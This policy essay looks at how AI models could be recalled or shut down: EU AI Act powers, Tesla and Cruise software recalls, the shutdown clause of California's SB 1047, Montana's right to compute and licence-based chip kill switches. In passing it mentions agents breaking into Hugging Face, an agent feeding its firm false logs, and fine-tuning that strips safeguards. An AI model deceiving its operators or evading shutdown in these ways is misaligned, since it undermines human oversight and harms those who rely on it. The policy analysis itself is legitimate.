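If a business has fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further for its own purposes, the effect depends on who holds the new version. A version made through the developer's API normally stays on the developer's servers and would go offline with the original. If the business has its own copy, the developer may be unable to access it. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a business as the provider of a new model if its changes took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission could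 then send an order to that business, which would have the same right to be heard. Below that threshold, which hardly any fine-tuning exceeds, the authorities would have to act against the product that contains the altered model.

### What a recall can do about published weights

An open licence does not exempt a developer from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The Commission could require the developer to take the files down, publish a corrected version and warn users. But these steps would not change copies that people had already downloaded, and the developer would probably have done all the law requires.

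EU legislators recognised this problem in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If users get round a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation gives "open-source releases" as an example. The passage concerns only that ban and a related one on child abuse material, but the same limit would apply in practice to a recall of published weights.

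The authorities could also look for people who run the copies. A company that sells a service based on downloaded weights is providing an AI system, so the authorities could order that system off the market. The Act places no duties on individuals who use a copy for purely personal purposes.

### High-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or safety components in some regulated products. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, without waiting for an official order, and inform the deployers. An employer could therefore find that the maker of its recruitment software had altered or disabled it.

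Article 79 requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to believe the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it gives the company no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

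Only Article 14 gives the operator a power of its own. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can reject its output or, where appropriate, halt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must stop in a safe state, because cutting the power to a machine while it is moving could injure someone.

Articles 14 and 20 do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 79 is in force, but until those dates an authority can enforce only the rules that already apply, such as the bans on certain practices.

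Many older systems will be exempt from the duties even then. A provider that put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements to an old system, because these would make all the new duties apply.

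The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The Office can use the powers of a market surveillance authority, which include making a product inoperable. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily income, or about $8.9 million for the company earning $65 billion a year. It therefore has stronger enforcement powers over a developer's chatbot than over the underlying model. This procedure can be slow too, because the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act on a national authority's request.

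### The first requests for information

The European Commission prefers to begin with informal talks, or "technical compliance dialogues", and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that models already on the market before August 2025 do not come under full enforcement until August 2027.

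The AI Office first used its formal powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers two sets of questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers and, he says, dealt with the Office directly.

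The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer. Under the Omnibus, companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system, but Article 101 allows fines for failing to answer a request about a general-purpose model.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that a request does not imply a breach. It also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, believes the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Her view is hard to test because these requests are the only reported use of the formal powers over models so far.

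### Whether the Act is fast enough for an emergency

The ordinary procedure would have prevented some of the faults of the American order in June. The Commission would have had to give Anthropic reasons and hear its reply, and it could have examined the jailbreak before deciding. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face finished in three days, less than the 10 working days that a developer normally has to comment.

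The July regulation allows the Commission to act urgently. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs to find only that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a *prima facie* finding).

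This route has several weaknesses. It requires an apparent breach, so it would not cover a model that proved dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule. The regulation sets no expiry date for an interim measure, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, limits such measures to a specified period. It is also unclear whether disobeying an interim measure can lead to a fine, because Article 101, on fines, lists measures under Article 93 but does not mention interim ones.

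A developer could also argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted. The Act lets the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, but an order to take a model off the market goes further. The Commission could cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to take interim measures in competition cases, though the Court required them to be temporary.

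Article 93 may be a safer basis for a recall. It doesn't require an evaluation or a breach first, and Article 18 of the 2019 regulation lets the Commission postpone the hearing in an emergency. Read together, the two articles would allow an immediate recall, backed by a fine, with a prompt review afterwards. No court has yet confirmed this reading.

The Commission's record with urgent measures is mixed. In 2019 it imposed interim measures on the chip maker Broadcom nearly four months after setting out its objections. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a rewards scheme in the TikTok Lite app, and TikTok suspended the scheme two days later. A large AI developer with many European customers might well respond as quickly.

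Even a prompt order would work only if the developer could carry it out, and the Act does not require a stop button for general-purpose models. A kill switch once proposed in California went well beyond anything the EU's negotiators considered, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Commission could ask about shutdown arrangements in its next requests for information, and so find out before an emergency which developers have a working switch.

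## Software recalls of driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars

Manufacturers can wirelessly replace the driver-assistance software in some privately owned cars through an over-the-air update. Unlike a recall under the EU AI Act, an American car recall normally leaves the car with its owner and requires the manufacturer to fix it.

### What American recall law requires

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. The government does not approve cars or their software before sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards. NHTSA reminded Tesla in a letter quoted by Teslarati that a manufacturer must start a recall once it determines that its vehicles contain a safety defect. If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can hear its arguments, make its own finding and order a recall, which the manufacturer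 can contest in court. In most cases, the manufacturer agrees to a "voluntary" recall before NHTSA orders one.

The manufacturer then has to repair or replace the car free of charge, or refund the owner. According to RecallCheck's *Vehicle Safety Recalls*, the duty to repair lasts at least 15 years from the car's first sale.

Federal law does not generally require owners to accept a recall repair. An owner who ignores the recall letter can keep driving the car and can sell it privately. Businesses face stricter rules. Dealers may not deliver new cars with unrepaired recalls, and large rental companies may not rent out cars with them. Federal law also forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. That rule doesn't apply to owners, and no safety standard requires automated steering.

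### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer had encountered stationary emergency vehicles.

The agency then reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. The agency concluded that Tesla, unlike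 other manufacturers, had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with software that let them use Autopilot very freely.

Tesla disagreed with this analysis but filed a recall on 12 December 2023 to settle the investigation. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars and estimates that all of them had the defect, which was that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy therefore changed how the car supervised its driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts:

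- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of a lever, and under which a driver who overrides the steering by accident also switches off the cruise control, so that the car slows down noticeably;
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls on roads other than highways;
- closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts;
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera;
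- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

Tesla planned to start sending out the update on the day it filed the recall, a week after deciding on the recall. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records 1,821,966 cars (90 per cent) as corrected by 1 May 2024 and 2,007,492 (98.8 per cent) by 28 January 2026. Recalls that require a workshop visit usually leave far more cars unrepaired. The remaining 23,728 may include cars whose owners refused the update, cars that rarely connect to the internet and cars that no longer run.

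### The inquiry into whether the remedy worked

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation because of the recall and opened a new one into the remedy. It had already found 20 crashes of cars with the update installed. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control kept running.

Twenty crashes among some 1.8 million corrected cars do not show that the update failed, because it might have prevented many others. A fair test would compare crashes per mile with and without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage, but the crash counts are less reliable because Tesla's remote data mostly covers crashes that set off airbags or similar equipment. Airbags open in only 18 per cent of crashes that American police report.

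The agency was also concerned about the remedy itself. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new checks after releasing them. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that Tesla had sent out further updates for related problems, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

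Tesla left the one-pull setting off in cars already on the road, so each owner had to find it in a menu and turn it on. Drivers could turn it off again just as easily, and the agency's testers did so while the car was moving. A car could therefore count as corrected with the setting off, even though this part of the remedy was supposed to keep drivers from thinking the car was still steering when it was not. The agency had found 111 crashes involving that mistake before the recall.

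NHTSA does not seem to have reached a result in its inquiry into whether Tesla's correction worked. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) shows Tesla still asking for more time to answer questions that August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) gives a timeline up to October 2026 that includes the opening of the inquiry but not its closure. Tesla corrected most of the cars within five months, but more than two years later the public still had no official finding.

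### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA has since turned mainly to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires constant supervision and costs $99 a month. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using the system. Electrek (2026) reports that the investigation covers about 2.88 million cars and that documented violations had risen from 58 to 80 by December.

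A second investigation, into driving in glare, dust and other poor visibility, covers 3,203,754 cars. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes any recall. Tesla had already changed how the system detects poor camera visibility, and NHTSA (2026) wants to find out which cars have the change and how well it works. The analysis was still running in August, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

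Other investigations ended without a recall. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* describes one that covered 2.59 million cars whose owners could move them around a car park by phone. Some had hit garage doors and parked cars, but nobody had reported an injury. Tesla improved the feature through ordinary updates, and NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 but reserved the right to act later. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA also closed an inquiry into sudden braking because it had found little danger to drivers.

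Correcting a fault without a recall is quick, but it gives owners and the public less information. A recall produces a public description of the defect, a letter to each owner and regular figures on how many cars the manufacturer has corrected, none of which an ordinary update requires.

In May 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, recalled the software of 1,212 fully driverless robotaxis because they could hit gates and chains. It had already finished updating them months before. In December it recalled its software again because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo first said it had fixed the problem.

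None of this shows what an update can do about a driver who stops paying attention altogether. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed this. It also reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera-based monitoring does not work if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

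### A fleet that belongs to its operator

California dealt differently with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, with immediate effect. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

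The suspension left the software unchanged. Cruise still owned working cars and could test them with a human at the wheel, but it could not legally run them without one in California. Two days later it stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country too. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind. Cruise had no private owners to persuade, so it could install the update across its fleet.

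The recall did not restore Cruise's permits, because the company also had to satisfy the department that it would report accidents honestly. Cruise never resumed its driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

California could act 22 days after the accident because a driverless taxi needs a permit. A private owner needs no permit to use Autosteer, and the Autopilot recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation. Tesla could probably have temporarily disabled Autosteer in most of the two million cars remotely within weeks. But recall law is about remedying a defect, and NHTSA has no quick equivalent of suspending a permit. Owners would also have lost a feature that most of them had used without an accident.

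### What an update must do under UN Regulation No. 156

United Nations Regulation No. 156 sets rules for vehicle software updates. The European Union and Japan apply it, but the United States does not. It has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. The manufacturer must record the software versions in its cars, protect updates against tampering, and check before each release whether the update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new approval.

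Before an over-the-air update starts, the manufacturer must tell the user what it is for, what it will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during installation. The car must have enough power to complete the update. If installing the update while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the car until installation is complete. Afterwards, the manufacturer must tell the user whether the update succeeded.

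If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. This protects the owner against a failed installation, but it does not let the owner go back to the old software if the new version installs correctly but is worse. The regulation also requires that owners be informed about updates but does not require their consent, so an owner could receive clear notice that a feature is about to disappear and have no right under the regulation to keep it.

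### Losing a feature, refusing an update and undoing it

A safety update can remove something the owner paid for. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable a function of Full Self-Driving that broke traffic law by letting them roll slowly through stop signs. When a manufacturer meets its recall duty by removing a feature, recall law does not require it to refund the owner for that feature. The owner would have to rely on the sales contract or consumer law.

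Manufacturers can also use the same connection to remove features for commercial reasons. Around the end of 2019, Tesla removed two driver-assistance options from a used Model S that a dealer had advertised as having them, then restored them after press reports.

Tesla owners normally start a software installation themselves, on the car's screen or by phone, so they can delay it. Customers of Fable 5 could not delay its new filter. The imaginary freight broker could leave its van on the old software for months, and might well do so if its drivers complained about constant warnings. Drivers can also defeat a safeguard without changing the software. Digital Trends mentions reports of Tesla owners fooling the cabin camera with plastic doll heads.

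### Whether owners should be able to refuse

The best reason to let owners refuse updates is that updates can be dangerous. In October 2021 a new test version of Full Self-Driving caused false collision warnings and sometimes sudden braking. Tesla quickly returned cars to the previous version and later recalled 11,704 of them. Owners who had waited a few days would have avoided the fault. Manufacturers also tend to combine safety repairs with unrelated changes, so an owner who wants only the repair has to accept the other changes too.

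However, the people in danger are often outside the car and have no say in the update. One of the crashes NHTSA reviewed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. The owners most likely to refuse stricter attention checks are probably those who find the existing ones annoying, and some of them will be the inattentive drivers Tesla designed the update for. The manufacturer may also have to pay when these drivers crash. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot and held it liable for about $243 million. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

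Germany has shown that a state can compel owners to accept a software update. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on diesel emissions, the authorities ordered a recall to change the engine software. Some owners refused, often because they feared the update would damage the engine or increase fuel consumption. Local authorities banned their cars from the road, and courts upheld the bans. Each car added only slightly to air pollution, so the argument for compulsion is stronger when a fault could kill someone.

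Under the milder approach of EU consumer law, a buyer who has been properly informed about an update but does not install it within a reasonable time generally loses the right to hold the seller responsible for faults the update would have prevented. This is fair between buyer and seller, but it does not protect pedestrians from a car that has not been updated.

If a driver-assistance function such as automatic steering is defective, the owner should be able to refuse the update and keep driving, but the function should stay off until the car has the corrected version. This would be better than either forcing the update or giving the owner a free choice. The same approach would not work for faulty brakes, where the only safe choices are to install the repair by a deadline or take the car off the road. In both cases, the manufacturer should have to offer the safety repair separately from its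 other changes, so that owners have less reason to refuse it.

Owners' refusal of the update was probably a small part of the problem in the Autopilot recall. Even if the owners of every car still uncorrected in January 2026 had refused, those cars would make up only 1.2 per cent of the total. The optional setting mattered more, because Tesla had left it off by default in the cars it updated. NHTSA could have dealt with this by requiring that the setting be on by default and that drivers be unable to change it while driving, without forcing anything on owners who rejected the whole update.

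## Privately held copies: California's SB 1047 and Montana's Right to Compute Act

Tesla could change nearly two million cars because they stayed connected to the company. Published model weights have no such connection. They are ordinary files that anyone who downloads them can copy without loss, move to a machine that never goes online and keep using after the developer has gone out of business. If the developer releases a corrected version, the existing copies stay the same.

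Withdrawing the original release of a model does little to stop people from using copies. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face. Software that fetched the files from that page stopped working, but users soon posted copies elsewhere on the same site.

A holder can also alter a copy with little additional data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for state legislators, cites leaked and possibly unreliable specifications according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It also cites OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 further examples, roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of that training data. Removing a safeguard may take no more than that, although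 teaching a model a new skill usually takes far more.

Llama 3, which Meta published in April 2024, had been downloaded 20 million times by that August, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Many people probably downloaded it more than once. Even so, an official who wanted to stop the model would have had to find an unknown number of holders in many countries, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

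### What California first meant by a full shutdown

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about ten times as many as the largest models of the day had used. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

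The April version of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which meant any individual, company or association. Read literally, the bill would have required a developer that published its weights to be able to stop the model on a stranger's server. The developer could have tried to build a remote lock into the files, but anyone with a copy could have removed it.

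Mowshowitz argues in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill never made a developer responsible for shutting down other people's copies. The wording gives him some support, because almost every computer is in somebody's possession, and the phrase about possession would have limited very little if it referred to possession by anyone at all. But a developer that relied on this reading and lost in court could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour.

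SB 1047 exempted models without dangerous capabilities, but few developers could have used the exemption. They had to claim it before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. A model also counted as dangerous if outside experts could give it dangerous capabilities by training it further. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that further training could add almost any capability, so hardly any model would qualify for the exemption.

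### The amendment for copies outside the developer's control

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes IBM and Meta, pointed out that developers of open models give up control by design. It asked legislators to limit the bill's duties to what a developer controls. It also feared that the bill would freeze open development at its 2024 level, though it conceded that no openly available model had yet reached the threshold.

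In early June, Wiener narrowed the definition to cover only computers held by the developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that the new text also excluded models obtained under a licence the developer did not grant case by case. In practice, this meant a standard licence that anybody could accept by downloading the files. The Chamber of Commerce found the exclusion hard to interpret and still too weak.

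The Assembly committee then proposed simpler wording that limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the new wording excluded downloaded copies. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

The California Legislature passed the bill with that limit in late August. The final text also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and to describe in advance when they would carry one out. The developer would ordinarily have decided whether to shut down a model, whereas the federal bill of 2026 would give that decision to a cabinet secretary. The California bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the shutdown duty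 might not have covered a copy that the developer had fine-tuned for less, although a court would probably have treated this as a drafting mistake.

Mowshowitz made the opposite objection to the amendment. He accepted that it made the bill clearer, but he thought it gave open models an exception precisely because nobody could shut them down. That is a fair description of the result, but the amendment was still right. A duty that no developer of open models can perform amounts to a ban on publishing them, and legislators who want such a ban should vote for it openly.

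SB 1047 would also have forbidden a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This check would have applied before the weights were published, while the developer still had the only copy.

Open-model developers therefore had reasons to keep opposing the bill after June. On 8 August, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI wrote to Wiener that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In the letter, which Mozilla (2024) published, they also warned that developers could not control how people use an open model without seriously harming privacy, and they objected that the bill's standard of "reasonable assurance" against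 harm was too vague. The final text replaced this with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, but Mozilla still opposed the bill.

The comparison with a word processor has limits, because a model might give an attacker skills he lacks, while writing a ransom note takes no skill. The bill partly accounted for this difference by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

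### The veto and California's later laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

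His veto message does not mention shutdown or published weights, so the veto did not resolve either issue. But his point about small models matters for both. Small models run on less expensive hardware, so more people can run them privately, and a threshold based on training cost would not cover them.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects employees who report safety violations. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) adds that the Attorney General can enforce the law with civil penalties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators dropped SB 1047's full-shutdown duty, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source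 development. SB 53 also lacks the earlier bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

CIO Dive reports that California added two measures in 2026: SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit.

These laws should help the state learn about dangerous models. They do not require a developer to have a working kill switch, and a developer may never hear of an incident involving someone else's copy of its model. Newsom has since told experts to consider a kill switch. If they recommend one, they will have to decide again how it would apply to published weights.

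### Montana's protection for computing

Montana's Right to Compute Act approached the question from the owner's side. State Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the Act, which became law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes it as the first law of its kind.

The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) bases the right to compute on the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. It covers "computational resources", which include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it very probably covers downloaded weights as well as the machine that runs them. State restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of these resources that infringe those rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government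 interest. The Act defines such an interest as one of the highest order, which the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. This resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law.

Suppose the freight broker is in Billings and runs its booking assistant on a downloaded model. Criminals use the same model to attack hospitals, and Montana orders everybody in the state to delete it. The state could easily show a compelling interest in protecting patients. It would argue that deletion is the only remedy because nobody can repair the copies remotely. The broker would answer that the order leaves the criminals' copies running, especially those outside Montana, and that the state could instead seize the machines used in the attacks. The broker would probably win, because an order that does not stop the attackers is hard to call necessary. The Act would not block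 an order to disconnect a machine being used in an attack, because it protects only lawful uses.

The Act would not have helped Montana's users of Fable 5 in June 2026. It binds only state and local government, so it does not change federal law or stop a developer from withdrawing a hosted model from customers in Montana. A later legislature could also repeal the Act or make an exception to it by an ordinary vote.

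Zolnikov's bill originally contained a shutdown duty. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), the text as he introduced it, differs from the enacted version in several ways:

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI that controls critical infrastructure | The deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to people within a reasonable time | The deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the AI |
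| Preparation for a failure | Yearly review and testing, with a plan for running the facility without the AI | No required tests or fallback plan |
| Interests that can justify a restriction | Public health or safety | Protecting the public |
| First example of a compelling interest | Making sure that people can shut the AI down | Making sure that the facility has a risk policy |
| Fees on computing | Subject to the test | Not mentioned |

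According to the Montana Legislature's copy, Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that replaced the shutdown duty. Montana Free Press still lists the bill under a title about "requiring shutdowns", which could mislead anyone who hasn't read the enacted text.

That text requires little of a power company or waterworks. The operator must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, when writing its policy, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The duty applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the Act does not define that term. It exempts many chatbots and cybersecurity tools. It also sets no deadline for writing the policy and no penalty for not writing one.

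Montana did little for owners' independence by removing the shutdown duty. The original clause would have given control of the shutdown to the facility's own operator, not the state, and a waterworks that cannot run without its AI depends heavily on the AI's supplier. Montana could have kept both the clause and the right to compute.

In 2025, New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, which would bind later legislatures more firmly than Montana's statute does. Ohio legislators introduced a bill much like Montana's. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, also adopted a version.

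### The case for leaving control with owners

Supporters of a right to compute regard a computer as property like any other, and running a model on it as a way of thinking and speaking. Montana's legislators wrote that some proposed restrictions on computing may infringe rights to property and free expression. On this view, the government has to justify stopping an owner from using a model, and the owner does not have to show that he needs it.

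The practical reasons are at least as strong. If the broker runs its own copy, its customers' emails stay in the office, and no provider keeps a record of them. The broker can also keep using the same version if a supplier raises its prices, goes bankrupt or receives a letter from a cabinet secretary.

Small companies gain most from this independence because they cannot afford to train a large model themselves. The AI Alliance says the software company Databricks alone has helped thousands of organisations adapt open models for their own use. Published weights also let outside researchers look for faults without asking the developer's permission.

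Owners are not always legally free to use their copies as they wish. Mozilla's letter notes that many developers release open models with legal or technical limits on their use. A licence may let the developer end the owner's right to use a copy, but it gives the developer no way to stop the machine running it.

### Harm to other people

Property rights do not include a right to injure other people. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported that offenders were using open-source AI models to make such images on their own computers. The children had no say in whether the offenders should have the models. The models' developers could not cut off the offenders by closing an account, as a company that hosts an image generator can. Developers would be equally unable to cut off an agent that attacked a hospital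 from a privately held copy.

The usual reply is that restrictions on owners mainly affect the law-abiding. If a state orders everyone to delete a model, the broker will comply and lose its assistant, while a criminal will secretly keep his copy. Officials could find hidden copies only by searching private computers, which would be very intrusive and unlikely to succeed.

This is a strong argument against trying to recall a model that is already widespread, but a weaker one against other measures. Some harm comes from careless or deceived owners, who would probably obey an order to disconnect. The firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, whose agent fed it false logs, is one example. Cloud companies and the websites that distribute weights are also mostly law-abiding. If they refuse to carry a dangerous model, a determined criminal will still find it, but many casual users will not bother.

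A government should therefore be able to get a quick order against a particular machine that is causing serious harm, with a court hearing soon afterwards. It should not make people delete a model just because others have misused it. Neither orders against particular machines nor forced deletion would be enough for a model with catastrophic abilities. The only reliable choice would be not to publish it, because once it was published, a lock in the chips would be the only control that didn't depend on finding the holders or getting their cooperation.

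### How much is already beyond recall

A recall could still matter if the most dangerous abilities existed only in closed models, so the time open models take to catch up is important. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated the lag at about a year in November 2024. In October 2025 it estimated an average of about three months on a broad index of tests. If the lag is still within that range, anyone with suitable hardware can run a model about as capable as the best closed ones were three months to a year ago.

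The lag may be longer for a particular skill, such as hacking, where Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above every other model. But the open-weight Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so the June order could not have made those findings unavailable, even to people in the countries it targeted.

One reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post argued that openly released models are probably fairly safe because they will always be somewhat behind closed ones. Another, who evaluates models, was already fairly confident in 2024 that some published models gave bad actors at least a little help. A model can lag behind the best closed model and still be harmful, since closed models keep improving and open ones follow them. The lag is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare, as Project Glasswing's partners were doing with Mythos 5 until the June order interrupted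 them.

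## Switches built into AI chips, and plans for an international halt

Anyone who runs a private copy of a model needs chips. If those chips worked only while an outside authority kept renewing its permission, the authority could stop every copy that depended on them. The usual form of this idea, called offline licensing, exists only as a design. A weaker measure, tracking where chips are, was close to becoming American law in December 2026.

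### How a chip can depend on a licence

Offline licensing relies on digital signatures. An authority, such as a regulator, holds a secret number called a private key and uses it to sign short messages. Every chip contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple version. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip then follows a fixed routine:

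1. When it starts up, or when its last licence runs out, it looks in its memory for a new one.
2. It checks the signature, the name of the chip and the serial number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

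In a milder variant, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions, an unlicensed chip keeps working at reduced capacity.

The chip never needs an internet connection, because its owner can email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand. The regulator stops a chip by not signing its next licence, so it doesn't need to send an "off" signal. Petrie would let chip makers distribute licences but not decide who gets them, since refusing a customer would be bad for their business.

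### A cluster whose licence is not renewed

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last about 6.8 days.

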